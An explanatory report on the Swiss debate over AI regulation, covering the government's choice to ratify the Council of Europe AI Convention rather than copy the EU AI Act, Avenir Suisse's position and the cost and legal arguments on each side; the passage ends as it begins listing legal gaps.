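# Avenir Suisse's case against a general Swiss AI law

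## What has Switzerland decided about regulating AI?

Switzerland has no general law on artificial intelligence. On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council, the country's seven-member government, decided to ratify the AI Convention, a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. It decided against a Swiss equivalent of the EU AI Act, which is far more detailed than the treaty and had come into force six months earlier. Swiss officials are now drafting the legal changes the treaty requires, and the government plans to publish the draft in spring 2027. Much of the Swiss debate is about how many of the new rules should apply to everyone and how many only to single fields such as medicine or transport. In this debate, Avenir Suisse, a liberal think tank, opposes a general AI law.

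### Three kinds of law

A *horizontal AI law* sets rules for AI across all sectors. The EU AI Act is the standard example, covering both software that ranks job applicants and software inside a medical device. *Sectoral regulation* places rules on AI in the laws of each field. For instance, the Swiss ordinance on automated driving specifies the care that people must take with self-driving vehicles and does not cover other uses of AI.

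*Technology-neutral law* governs conduct or harm, whatever technology is involved. Swiss road-traffic law imposes strict liability, so an injured person can claim compensation without proving fault. According to the *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), which the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) prepared for the government's decision, strict liability and compulsory insurance already rule out a liability gap for self-driving cars.

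The Swiss Data Protection Act is horizontal in the ordinary sense, because it applies in every sector. But it is not an AI law, since it protects personal data whether a person or an AI system processes them. A good deal of Swiss law already applies to AI in this way, and the dispute is over whether to add a law specifically about AI.

Other countries do not agree on how to regulate AI. When OFCOM compared 20 of them in 2024, the EU states had a general AI law, and Brazil, Canada and South Korea were working on their own. The United Kingdom and Israel preferred to regulate sector by sector, which they considered better suited to a fast-changing technology. Japan and Singapore, among others, gave private firms only voluntary guidelines.

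### The EU AI Act and the AI Convention

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by the danger they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It imposes no duties on systems with little or no risk, and only transparency duties on those with limited risk. A *high-risk system*, for example one that an employer uses in hiring, may enter the market only under strict conditions, which include risk assessment, good-quality data and detailed documentation. The Act also prohibits a few uses, with some exceptions, such as social scoring, which means rating people by their social behaviour. Most of the text concerns the providers of high-risk systems, who develop them or put them on the market, but deployers, who use the systems in their own work, have duties too. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can write, translate and process images. Swiss firms that sell AI systems in the EU must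 comply with the Act whatever Switzerland decides. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the Act in a package known as the Digital Omnibus.

The AI Convention is much looser. The Council of Europe adopted it in May 2024, after 57 countries had negotiated it under a Swiss chair. States that ratify it agree to protect human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law throughout an AI system's life, from design to retirement. They must also give people legal remedies and have some means of assessing the risks and adverse effects of AI. They can largely decide how to meet these obligations. The law firm Homburger stresses in *Swiss AI Regulation* that the treaty contains no specific prohibitions and only obliges states to assess whether they need any. The treaty does not cover national defence or most research and development.

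The treaty's provisions apply directly to public authorities. For private actors, a state must "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and it must declare what measures it will take. OFCOM concluded that the treaty would cover Switzerland's private sector only where fundamental rights also have effect between private parties, for instance through a private-law statute. But it also concluded that business self-regulation alone would not meet the treaty's obligations. Ratification therefore requires some binding rules for private actors, even if the drafters keep them light.

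### The options on the table in February 2025

In November 2023 the Federal Council asked OFCOM and the foreign ministry's Europe Division to survey the possible approaches. They presented three, each of which includes the previous one and goes further.

The most modest option was to continue regulating sector by sector. Each specialist authority would keep adjusting the law in its own field, with occasional changes to cross-sector laws such as the Data Protection Act, and Switzerland would stay out of the AI Convention. OFCOM expected this to cost least, since it required no new bodies or coordination, and saw an advantage in dealing with problems where they arise. But it considered the approach less suited to problems common to all sectors, and foresaw extra legislative work, divergent solutions and continuing legal uncertainty. For example, if a bank and a hospital each use AI to make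 decisions about people, separate rule-makers may set different rules on how those people can find out why a decision went against them. OFCOM's survey of the federal agencies, which would do this work, found support for handling shared problems such as transparency uniformly.

The middle course was to ratify the AI Convention while sectoral work continued. OFCOM identified three areas in which ratification would force changes to Swiss law: transparency, the assessment of risks and impacts, and oversight. It then sketched a minimum version and a more extensive one. The distance between them is considerable, as the measures that OFCOM offered as examples make plain:

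| | Minimum implementation | More extensive implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of AI systems | Systems that the state uses | Possibly private systems as well |
| Risk and impact assessment | Public bodies and a small circle of private actors, in less detail | A wider circle of private actors, in more detail, perhaps with confirmation by an authority |
| Discrimination | No extension of fundamental-rights guarantees | Possibly stronger protection against discrimination by private actors |
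| Supervision | Existing authorities, with new powers to investigate but not to issue decisions or sanctions | Powers to issue decisions or impose sanctions |
| Federal coordination | An existing agency or a network of existing bodies | Possibly a new office |

The most ambitious course was to ratify the AI Convention and also regulate AI systems as products, on the model of the EU AI Act. Swiss risk classes and any Swiss bans would have to mirror the European ones, and OFCOM thought a separate law would probably be the sensible place for these rules. Every Swiss provider would have to meet EU standards, even if it never meant to sell in the EU. Swiss products with AI components could then reach the EU market with fewer hurdles, but OFCOM wrote that this would happen only if the EU agreed to extend the mutual recognition agreement, under which each side accepts the other's conformity assessments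 for certain products. Even without the extension, Switzerland would regulate AI almost as densely as an EU member state, and would probably create new barriers to imports from non-EU countries that had not followed the Act.

### What the Federal Council chose

The government chose the middle course. It would ratify the AI Convention and make the necessary changes to Swiss law. OFCOM's *AI regulation* (2025), published the same day, announced that work on rules for particular sectors, such as healthcare and transport, would continue. Changes to the law should be as sector-specific as possible, with general rules only in central areas that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection. Non-binding measures would supplement the legislation.

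The Federal Council's approach has three aims: to strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, to safeguard fundamental rights and to increase public trust in AI. The Council expressly counted economic freedom among those rights, so a company that objects to a burdensome duty can appeal to rights as well as to innovation. OFCOM describes the aims as complementary, but they may sometimes conflict, and the Federal Council did not rank them. For example, a public register of private AI systems might raise trust but annoy developers.

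The official summaries of the decision also do not use the words "minimum" or "more extensive". The preference for sectoral changes suggests something near the minimum. *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, Burkhalter's briefing on the legal aspects of AI from the Bern University of Applied Sciences, likewise describes state actors as the treaty's main addressees. But the people drafting the bill were left to decide how far the duties on private firms will go, which is the choice that matters most to business.

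### From the decision to December 2026

Switzerland signed the AI Convention on 27 March 2025, according to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty will bind the country only if the government ratifies it. Before ratifying, the government must consult cantons, parties and interest groups on a draft, submit a formal proposal to parliament and, if enough citizens demand one, hold a popular vote.

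The consultation on the bill is running late. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*, the bill was to be ready for consultation by the end of 2026. On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council instead took note of an interim report, and OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published that day, puts the consultation in spring 2027. Binding rules are probably some years away.

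The Federal Office of Justice leads the drafting, together with OFCOM and the foreign ministry. The draft will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. These subjects all cut across industries, which fits a little awkwardly with the promise of sector-specific law, although Swiss IT Magazine's report on the interim results, *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026), repeats the government's position that general rules will stay within areas relevant to fundamental rights. In 2025 OFCOM treated the choice between a new law and amendments to existing ones as a technical question for later. Its October update uses the term "draft act" and lists the subjects but does not specify which form the rules will take. They could be a short set of amendments to the Data Protection Act or a free-standing AI statute, and opponents of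 a general AI law would presumably react very differently to each.

The measures without legal force are further along. They are to include dialogues within industries, guidelines, technical or professional standards and voluntary commitments, and OFCOM is responsible for turning them into a plan. It published its first two documents with the interim report. One is a survey of all federal agencies that lists current and planned AI measures in fields such as transport, energy, health and the media. The other is a guide for associations and companies that want to write their own code of conduct, with ready-made passages at three levels of detail and a suggested procedure for agreeing on them. Before that, the Swiss government had convened an advisory board under Federal Councillor Albert Rösti to hear ideas on self-regulation from the media and energy industries. Codes of conduct could shape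 daily practice well before any law does, but companies are free to ignore them.

Parliament has also begun to prepare. Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) reported on 5 October that nearly 30 of its 246 members had formed a cross-party group on AI, supported by the software company Salesforce and the user association SwissAI. The group's president, Dominik Blunschy of the Centre party, wants good conditions for innovation and clear limits where necessary, a position that most sides of the debate could accept.

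The group is also watching an international AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva in June 2027. Linda de Ventura, a Social Democratic member of parliament, and 14 co-signatories want the government to use the summit to start work on a binding international agreement about severe risks from especially capable AI. The Federal Council opposed their motion in November 2026, though it shares part of the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). The motion concerns an additional treaty and does not change the domestic draft or its timetable.

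### Avenir Suisse and economiesuisse

Fourteen Swiss companies with international business founded Avenir Suisse in 1999, according to Swissinfo's *Avenir Suisse*, though the think tank's own brochure, *The Think Tank for Switzerland* (2025), gives the year as 2000. It has about 30 staff and offices in Zurich and Lausanne, and says it is committed to free markets, individual responsibility and a liberal state. Private donors fund it. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists 124 companies and individuals as donors and a regular annual budget of 5.5 million francs. The think tank accepts no commissioned research, and in *Our Donors* it argues that its broad backing keeps it free of special interests. The donors come from all branches of the economy, so some of them would presumably bear the costs of an AI law. Its *About Us* page rules out taking part in consultations on draft laws or in referendum campaigns.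 It works through studies, the press and contacts with policymakers, and says politicians have taken up several of its ideas, including a "deletion week" for cutting red tape. In 2025 its deputy director, Jérôme Cosandey, left to run the Labour Directorate at the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs.

People easily confuse Avenir Suisse with economiesuisse, the Swiss business federation, which does lobby on new laws and take part in campaigns. In *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* ("Good news from the Federal Council"), economiesuisse welcomed the February 2025 decision as far-sighted, argued that existing laws can already deal with many of the questions AI raises, and praised the plan to use industry agreements alongside legislation. When the consultation opens in 2027, economiesuisse can file a formal response to the draft, but Avenir Suisse will not if it keeps to its own rule.

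## What does Avenir Suisse argue?

Avenir Suisse does not appear to have published a full argument against a general AI law. In March 2026 the AI page of its English website listed only an interview about taxing AI, and its other recent comments on AI mostly concern jobs. Calling the think tank an opponent of a general AI law is therefore an inference. The inference is reasonable because the interview contains an argument against taxing AI differently from other technologies, and because Avenir Suisse has fought the adoption of EU rules on sustainability reporting. But the interview contains nothing about the EU AI Act, the AI Convention or the planned Swiss bill.

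### The argument against an AI tax

The interview, *Taxing Progress Is Absurd*, appeared in the magazine *Facts* on 26 September 2025. The St. Gallen-Appenzell chamber of commerce asked Patrick Leisibach, a senior fellow at Avenir Suisse, about proposals for a special tax on AI. Such a tax might replace revenue that the state loses if AI destroys jobs, or it might pay for retraining. One version would tax the wages that a company saves when AI takes over a job. Leisibach rejects all of this, and his argument, as Avenir Suisse published it, rests on four premises:

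1. The state already taxes what AI earns. Corporate and income taxes cover the profits, so an extra levy would tax them twice. This is a claim about how tax law works, and Leisibach gives no figures for it.
2. Taxing one technology distorts investment. Companies would buy whatever gets the best tax treatment instead of whatever is most productive, which would hurt a high-wage country that competes through productivity. Leisibach asserts this without an example.
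3. Nobody can reliably tell what AI has caused. A job may disappear because of a reorganisation, outsourcing or weak demand, even if the company has also introduced AI. These are hypothetical examples.
4. Companies can leave. If Switzerland taxed AI alone, they could move their activities to practically any other country. Leisibach points out that no country has introduced such a tax, but he names no company that has moved for a reason like this.

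He concludes that the tax system should treat AI like any other technology. The share of wages in Swiss national income has been stable for years, he says, so he sees no sign yet that owners of capital are gaining at employees' expense. But if inequality got worse, he would adjust the existing tax system.

### Would the argument work against an AI law?

Someone could adapt these premises to regulation, though some survive the move better than others.

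Avenir Suisse's strongest argument is about distortion. A horizontal AI law singles out a technology, much as an AI tax would. An employer who ranks job applicants with AI would have duties that one who ranks them by hand does not, even if both discriminate equally. Some employers might then avoid AI even where it would be cheaper or fairer. However, a general AI tax would fall on harmless and harmful uses alike, whereas the EU AI Act largely spares the harmless ones. There may also be a good reason to treat the two employers differently, since one faulty program can repeat a mistake across thousands of applications.

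The argument that existing law is already sufficient is harder to make. Corporate tax applies to profits however a company earns them, so Leisibach's premise is almost true by definition. It is much less clear whether the laws on liability, data protection and discrimination cover the harms that AI can cause, and the answer depends on the details of each law.

Working out what AI has caused is mostly a problem for the tax, because officials must guess what a company would have done without AI before they can tax the wages it has saved. Leisibach expects arbitrary decisions and bureaucracy to follow, which is the closest he comes to an argument about legal uncertainty. A law on AI systems must define an AI system and say which uses count as risky. This will produce borderline cases, but nobody has to work out why a job disappeared.

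The threat that companies will leave depends heavily on Switzerland acting alone. If Switzerland copied the EU AI Act, a company that moved from Zurich to Munich would face much the same rules. The argument still has some force because the company could move to a country without such rules, but its EU sales would still be subject to the Act.

In a newsletter item on international rankings, Avenir Suisse also reported that Switzerland remains unrivalled in innovation and in attracting talent but is losing ground in AI. The item introduced an article by Leisibach and Agustina Rodriguez Widmer. A general Swiss AI law cannot explain the decline, because the country has never had one. Such a law could still make matters worse, but the ranking result is not evidence that it would.

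### Jobs and the pace of change

In the 2025 interview, Leisibach is optimistic about AI. He says it doubles his productivity in tasks such as research and sharpening arguments, but a person still has to operate it and check the results. He also says that every great wave of technology has created more jobs than it destroyed. He expects some losses but thinks the changes will be "gradual, not shocking", because people and institutions adapt slowly.

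His main historical example is the cash machine of the 1970s. In an editorial summarised in Avenir Suisse's *Weshalb es bei der Kita Politik ein Umdenken braucht* (2026), he uses it to argue that new technologies usually take over single tasks, not whole jobs. Avenir Suisse's own analysis, reported in *Does it spark joy* (2026), found that 80% of office workers potentially face competition from AI. He may be able to stay calm about this finding because a clerk can compete with AI for part of the work and still keep the job.

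The tone had changed somewhat by the following summer. Avenir Suisse's *Newsletter Nr. 28/2026*, published in July, introduced another interview with Leisibach by saying that AI was changing the labour market faster than many had expected and that confident use of AI was the decisive competitive advantage. This does not strictly contradict what he said in 2025, but it is in some tension with the earlier emphasis on gradual change.

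The pace at which AI changes the economy also matters for regulation. If change is slow, lawmakers can wait for problems to appear and then amend the relevant laws. Faster change makes waiting riskier, but it also makes detailed rules go out of date sooner. In the 2025 interview, Leisibach discusses only jobs, incomes and taxes. He does not address this trade-off, or risks such as biased hiring software or a medical system that gives wrong advice.

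### The cost of copying an EU rule

The think tank's clearest argument against adopting EU regulation concerns the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which obliges companies to report on their environmental and social effects. Michele Salvi and Philippe Güttinger analysed the directive in *Sustainably More Bureaucratic*, published on 18 August 2025. According to Avenir Suisse's *Swiss Insights (09/2025)*, the Federal Council wanted to adopt the directive at the time, and Salvi and Güttinger estimated that this would cost Swiss companies hundreds of millions. In a German newsletter that August, Avenir Suisse described the figure as an annual cost and a multiple of what companies spend today.

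The September newsletter gives the result without the calculation. In principle, such an estimate needs the number of companies the rule covers and the extra cost for each, beyond what it already spends on reporting. The same method could work for AI, but the numbers would be harder to find. Reporting duties depend largely on a company's size, which official statistics record, whereas duties under the EU AI Act depend on what a system does and whether the company provides it or only uses it. A start-up with ten employees that sells hiring software could have heavy duties, while a large retailer that uses AI only to forecast demand might have almost none. An estimate for AI would therefore need a count of high-risk systems, and it would have to exclude the costs of Swiss exporters that must follow the Act anyway.

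The sustainability figure is a reason to take the cost of copying EU rules seriously, but it does not show what a Swiss version of the AI Act would cost.

The second part of Salvi and Güttinger's case applies more easily to AI. The EU has begun to doubt its own reporting rules, and Avenir Suisse thinks this should make Switzerland reconsider. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission has similarly proposed simplifying the AI Act. A country that copied the original Act might soon have stricter rules than the EU, though a simpler Act would also be easier to copy.

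The Federal Council wanted to adopt the reporting directive but has already ruled out copying the AI Act. Legislators can also learn little about how to implement the AI Convention from the cost of copying an EU law.

### The wider view of regulation

Avenir Suisse distrusted imported rules before the EU AI Act existed. On 1 March 2019 it published Haig Simonian's *Trade Should Be Free and Extraterritoriality Avoided*, which it summarised as a criticism of "one size fits all" attempts to export a country's rules and standards. The same criticism could also be made of the AI Act's reach over Swiss exporters. But it does not settle what Switzerland should do at home, where not copying the Act mainly spares companies that serve the Swiss market.

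Avenir Suisse also writes about the growth of the state. *Government Growth out of Control*, a 2023 study by Lukas Rühli, Jürg Müller and three colleagues, examines the government's footprint in Switzerland from four perspectives. In an April 2025 newsletter, Avenir Suisse reported that Federal Councillor Albert Rösti had referred to its publication *Vermessenes Staatswachstum* in a speech about pressures on the Swiss economy. According to the newsletter, the public sector employs 950,000 people, or 23% of the potential workforce, and its employment grew by 13% over ten years, against 8% in the private sector. A new AI authority would add slightly to these numbers. Most of the cost of an AI law would probably come from paperwork and testing at companies, which public employment figures don't measure.

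Müller also discusses government intervention more generally in a column summarised in Avenir Suisse's *Swiss Insights 10/2025* (2025). He compares the economy to a wild garden, a complex ecosystem that outside interference can disrupt, and wants the government to consider four principles before it intervenes. In another column, summarised in Avenir Suisse's *Kantone Uebertriebener Budget Pessimismus* (2026), he argues that Switzerland should help start-ups by improving the legal framework, not through subsidies.

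Avenir Suisse's reform proposals apply to business in general. In *Antworten auf den Zollkonflikt*, Müller, Leisibach and colleagues (2025) responded to new American tariffs by proposing domestic reforms that Switzerland could make within a year, including simpler rules on working hours, rest periods and time recording. This suggests a preference for lightening the law that applies to every company. It is not an alternative plan for AI, which would have to specify which laws to change and which authorities should supervise the result. Leisibach comes closest to such a plan when he says he would adjust the existing tax system if inequality rose.

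### How economiesuisse and Swico differ

On AI law, economiesuisse takes an explicit position, which Avenir Suisse's interview does not. Its dossier *KI in der Schweiz* (December 2023) argues that hasty or excessive regulation could stifle AI's opportunities, and that other countries will use AI's potential if Switzerland does not allow it. The dossier accepts only selective, flexible changes to existing laws and expressly rejects AI-specific legislation, above all on the EU model. The president of economiesuisse, Christoph Mäder, repeated the call for a principle-based framework in *Künstliche Intelligenz gescheit regeln* (2025), shortly after the government's decision. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schweiz*, a July 2024 position paper from the Swiss digital industry association Swico, presents the country as an AI pioneer that could become a global hub, and describes the Swiss path as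 pragmatic and focused on opportunities. Leisibach shares economiesuisse's worry about losing business to other countries, but he applies it to a tax rather than to regulation.

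## Would an EU-style law make Switzerland less innovative and less attractive?

A Swiss copy of the EU AI Act would mainly burden companies that sell high-risk systems only in Switzerland. Companies that sell in the EU must already follow the Act, wherever they are based. Business groups also claim that such a law would hold back innovation across the whole economy, but so far they have relied on their own judgement and have not supported the claim with measurements.

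### Which Swiss firms the Act already binds

A Swiss company must comply with the EU AI Act if it sells products with AI components in the EU or operates an AI system whose results people use there, according to a Federal Council passage reproduced in datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*. The second condition can apply to companies that sell no software. For example, a Zurich recruitment agency that uses AI to rank applicants for a German employer would have to comply even if its program runs on a Swiss server. A Swiss bank that uses AI to serve EU residents could count as a deployer or even as a provider, according to cdbf.ch's *Digital Omnibus II*, a commentary on financial law.

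Many of these companies will notice little difference. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, expects only a small minority of AI applications to count as high-risk. But Meyers also calls the risk categories crude. For instance, all AI that evaluates learning outcomes in education counts as high-risk, even where it could do a lot of good.

### What compliance costs

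*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the European Commission estimates the extra cost of compliance for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 per system. This is on top of what a provider would spend anyway, so the estimate assumes some normal level of testing and documentation. The figure is a forecast, because the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027. It also leaves out products that companies launch late or never build.

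Interviews with companies give some idea of which ones would find the AI Act most burdensome. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study commissioned by the Bertelsmann Stiftung and supported by the German AI Association, reports on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Most of the companies supported the Act's aims. Empion, which sells recruitment software, said it had always documented its systems as part of good engineering and found the requirements feasible. The bank N26 complained of having to document the same things twice, because it saw an overlap of about 90% between the Act's conformity assessment and one part of the German banking rules it already follows. Smaller companies worried about the staff and time that compliance would take.

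Fifteen interviews can show how costs arise, but not how large they are across an economy. N26's complaint is still relevant to Switzerland, where a horizontal AI law would also apply in addition to detailed rules for banks and medical devices.

### Three firms with the same product

Suppose three companies each sell one program that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk system under the Act. A firm in St. Gallen has only Swiss customers. A Zurich firm sells in Switzerland and Germany. An American provider is choosing between Zurich and Munich for its European office and wants to sell in both countries. With the Commission's estimate, their costs look roughly like this:

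| | No Swiss AI law | Swiss copy of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| St. Gallen firm | Nothing under the Act | €23,850 to €40,400 |
| Zurich exporter | €23,850 to €40,400 for its EU sales | The same, plus any separate Swiss paperwork |
| American provider | €23,850 to €40,400 for its EU sales, in either city | The same, plus any separate Swiss paperwork, in either city |

The table leaves out general Swiss law and whatever duties the AI Convention brings, since these would apply in both columns.

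The St. Gallen firm has good reason to object to a Swiss copy of the EU law. If its annual revenue is one million francs, and a euro is worth about a franc, the copy would cost it between 2% and 4% of a year's sales. It would get little in return unless it later expanded into the EU, in which case it would already have done most of the work needed to comply there.

A Swiss copy of the EU law would change much less for the Zurich exporter. It could sell a cheaper version in Switzerland that doesn't meet the EU rules, but maintaining two versions of a program is seldom worth the trouble. The exporter might even welcome a Swiss law, because its St. Gallen competitor would lose a cost advantage.

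The American provider's choice of city barely affects its compliance costs, because the duties depend mainly on where it sells the program and where people use the results. A Swiss copy of the EU law would make the Swiss market slightly more expensive to serve, even for a provider based in Munich. The provider may still dislike the law, perhaps because it expects further rules later, but that worry about the political climate is much harder to quantify.

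The national cost therefore depends heavily on how many companies resemble the one in St. Gallen.

### Would alignment open the EU market?

In Swissinfo's *Can Switzerland steer a safe course to AI innovation?*, published just after the government's decision of February 2025, Gabriel Meier, a lawyer at MLL Legal, recommended a framework closely aligned with the EU's AI Act, since Swiss companies in the EU market must comply with it anyway. Meier also preferred one law for all sectors to separate minimum rules for each, and doubted that the government's approach would satisfy the EU.

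Meier is right that exporters will comply with the EU's rules anyway. But a Swiss copy of those rules would therefore add a burden for companies that don't export, and opponents can fairly object to that. So Meier's case needs some further benefit, most obviously easier access to the EU market.

The mutual recognition agreement between Switzerland and the EU spares exporters a second round of product checks. According to the Swiss foreign ministry (EDA), it covers 73% of the industrial products that Switzerland exports to the EU, across 20 sectors including machinery, medical devices and lifts. But as OFCOM pointed out, it would spare exporters duplicate checks under the AI Act only if the EU agreed to extend it. Switzerland could therefore take on the burden of a similar law without gaining easier access to the EU market. A cautious government would want the EU's commitment before putting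 such a law into force.

Even an amended agreement would help some exporters far more than others. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, notes that among stand-alone high-risk uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. The Zurich firm with the hiring program would save little because it would have no outside certificate for the EU to recognise. A manufacturer of AI-based medical devices, which often need outside approval, has more to gain.

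Like Meier, economiesuisse wants compatibility with the EU, but through a tailor-made Swiss approach. Its staff members Anthamatten and Stauffacher (2026) write in *Überbordende Digitalregulierung* ("Excessive digital regulation") that digital regulation is not part of the existing packages of Swiss-EU treaties or the new one, Bilaterals III. They see no reason for Switzerland to adopt such rules without being required to.

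That is true of the AI Act as a whole, but machinery may be an exception. In 2026 the EU decided to regulate AI in machines mainly through its machinery law, and the Commission must add the corresponding AI requirements to that law, to apply by August 2028. The mutual recognition agreement covers machinery, so Switzerland will probably have to match those requirements if it wants its machine builders to keep their easy access to the EU market. Part of the AI Act could thus enter Swiss law without a general AI law, which supporters of sectoral regulation could accept.

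### What the EU changed in 2026

The EU adopted the AI part of the Digital Omnibus on 8 July 2026, and it came into force later that month. Its most important effect is to delay the duties for high-risk AI. For stand-alone systems, such as hiring programs, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they will start on 2 August 2028.

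The other changes are smaller. All small and medium-sized companies may now use a simplified quality management system, which the Act had reserved for the very smallest. Companies must support their employees' AI literacy but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. The EU also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so an AI feature that only makes a machine more convenient should not count as high-risk. The Act became stricter in one respect, as it now bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and exempts providers that take reasonable precautions against such misuse.

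The delay has not suspended the rest of the Act. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Act sets broad requirements, and standards translate them into concrete steps. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The EU concedes that the late standards, together with the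 late creation of national authorities, made the burden "heavier than expected". Tiplu, a medical software company that Hacker and colleagues interviewed, did not know how its products would be audited or which processes it should already be building.

A Swiss copy of the EU's AI Act would have relied on the same missing standards. Switzerland would also have had to move its deadlines whenever the EU did, or require compliance before its larger neighbours. In *Regulation meets innovation*, a personal opinion piece published by the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), the academy's Manuel Kugler concludes that Switzerland should regulate AI sector by sector where possible and base any law on established international standards. The EU's trouble supports the second recommendation more directly than the first, because sectoral rules for AI need technical standards too. The delays are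 mainly a reason not to copy the Act before the standards exist, and by 2028 Switzerland might be able to copy a system that works.

Anthamatten and Stauffacher argue from the Omnibus that rules are much harder to remove than to introduce, because every rule creates its own interest groups, supervisory bodies and defenders. The Omnibus partly supports this. As cdbf.ch described at the time, the Commission had proposed to drop companies' AI literacy duty and the duty to register systems that fall into a high-risk category but that the provider considers harmless. The final law only softened both. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

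Anthamatten and Stauffacher slightly overstate their case when they say that business gets hardly any noticeable relief. Sixteen more months to comply helps a company that sells hiring software, and the new treatment of machinery removes an overlap. But Meyers warned in 2025 that the Act's main burden probably lay in its substantive demands on AI firms, which did not seem to be up for debate, and most of those demands remain.

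### Where the 28 billion francs come from

The best-known number in the Swiss debate comes from *KI-Standort Schweiz* ("Switzerland as an AI location"), a 2024 white paper that PwC produced with economiesuisse and Swico. The paper names no separate client. All three organisations have an interest in the subject, since the two associations oppose a Swiss law on the EU model and PwC develops AI applications for clients, several of which appear in the paper as case studies.

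The paper forecasts that AI could raise Swiss gross value added by about 28 billion francs, or 3.6%, over roughly ten years. The researchers started with estimates by the consultancy McKinsey and PwC's own strategy arm of how much AI will change revenue in different industries. They assigned these to 20 sectors of the Swiss economy, averaged them and weighted the sectors by size. This gave 65 billion francs of extra output, of which they assumed 43% would become value added. For the jobs estimates, they also used studies by Goldman Sachs and PwC UK, and assumed that the total number of jobs would stay constant.

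Other forecasts from 2024 differ widely. The paper cites 80 to 85 billion francs from the Implement Consulting Group and 92 billion from Accenture, based on different assumptions.

Regulation plays no part in this calculation. It comes up later, when the paper compares three scenarios:

- *Standstill*: Switzerland keeps its present law, and courts interpret it case by case.
- *Evolution*: Switzerland amends existing laws where it finds specific problems.
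- *Rupture*: Switzerland writes a comprehensive new AI law, much as the EU did.

The paper rates each scenario on seven criteria, including innovation, reasonable effort and ethical standards. Evolution scores clearly best and rupture worst. According to a note under the chart, the rating is purely qualitative and reflects the authors' professional judgement, so the paper assumes the effect of regulation rather than measuring it.

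Some of the ratings also follow from the choice of criteria. One criterion is technological neutrality, which a law about AI can hardly satisfy. Another is international compatibility, where Avenir Suisse sees considerable risks in a new AI law, even though it lists compatibility with the EU among that law's advantages.

According to the summary, Switzerland could fail to realise the 28 billion francs without intelligent rules. But a bad law would cost the full amount only if it prevented every gain from AI, including gains from the many uses that the EU AI Act barely regulates. The direct costs of compliance are tiny by comparison. At the Commission's estimate, and again counting a euro as a franc, they would reach 1% of the 28 billion only if there were between 7,000 and 12,000 high-risk systems.

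If an AI law did serious economic damage, it would more likely do so by delaying or discouraging the use of AI. Implement forecasts that AI will add 11% to Swiss GDP if companies adopt it widely, but only 3% if they adopt it late. However, PwC's account of the forecast does not link late adoption to regulation, and a shortage of skilled workers could also cause it. Meyers writes that technology companies appear to have occasionally slowed or paused the release of AI features in Europe, at least partly because of the Act. But he thinks other factors matter much more than regulation for the EU's weak growth.

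The white paper also warns against leaving the law as it is, because unclear liability and implicit bans on automated processes could put off investors. Its model for evolving the law is the Swiss approach to blockchain, where parliament adapted several existing laws to the technology.

### Can Swiss data settle the question?

The canton of Zurich wants to become a global AI hub, and its economics minister, Carmen Walker Späh, argues for lean regulation. In Netzwoche's *Warum Zürich für eine möglichst schlanke KI-Regulierung kämpft* (2026), she says that information and communication technology contributes about 9% of the canton's value added and 8% of its jobs. She also says that excessive rules can scare off investors and push companies and talented people towards more flexible places. The percentages cover the whole technology sector, of which AI is only a part. They also don't show that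 lean regulation made the sector this large. Low taxes, good universities or high salaries could explain its size just as well.

Erich Herzog of economiesuisse told Swissinfo that a principle-based framework provides legal clarity and can attract investors. This is plausible too, but he gave no data for it.

Better figures on AI start-ups, investment and jobs would not yet show whether the EU's AI Act makes countries less innovative or less attractive to AI companies, because its high-risk duties have not started. So far, the Act can have contributed to any difference in AI investment between Zurich and Munich only through the duties already in force and companies' expectations about the rest. A fairer test will be possible after December 2027. If investment in hiring software then grew faster in Switzerland than in Germany or Austria, while investment in low-risk AI grew at the same rate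 in all three countries, the Act would be a likely cause of the difference.

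## Does existing Swiss law give enough certainty and protection?

Existing Swiss law forbids much of the harm that AI can do, but the people affected often have no good way to discover or prove that harm. According to economiesuisse, existing laws can already deal with many of the questions AI raises. Avenir Suisse makes a comparable argument only about taxes. A federal working group also considered the law sufficient in 2019. The Federal Office of Justice reviewed the question again because companies and authorities had started using AI in many more fields. Its *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024) reached a more mixed conclusion.

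### What the Federal Office of Justice found

The office went through the AI Convention article by article and checked whether federal law already met each obligation. It did not examine cantonal law.

The office saw little need for change in several areas. Criminal law applies whatever tool an offender uses, so defrauding someone with a deepfake is still fraud. The same is true of the Civil Code's protection of personality, which covers a person's image and voice. A Basel court applied these ordinary rules when a politician published an AI-generated fake video of a rival during an election campaign, and it found that he had violated her rights. The office also saw no practical problems so far with contracts concluded by software.

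It found four main gaps:

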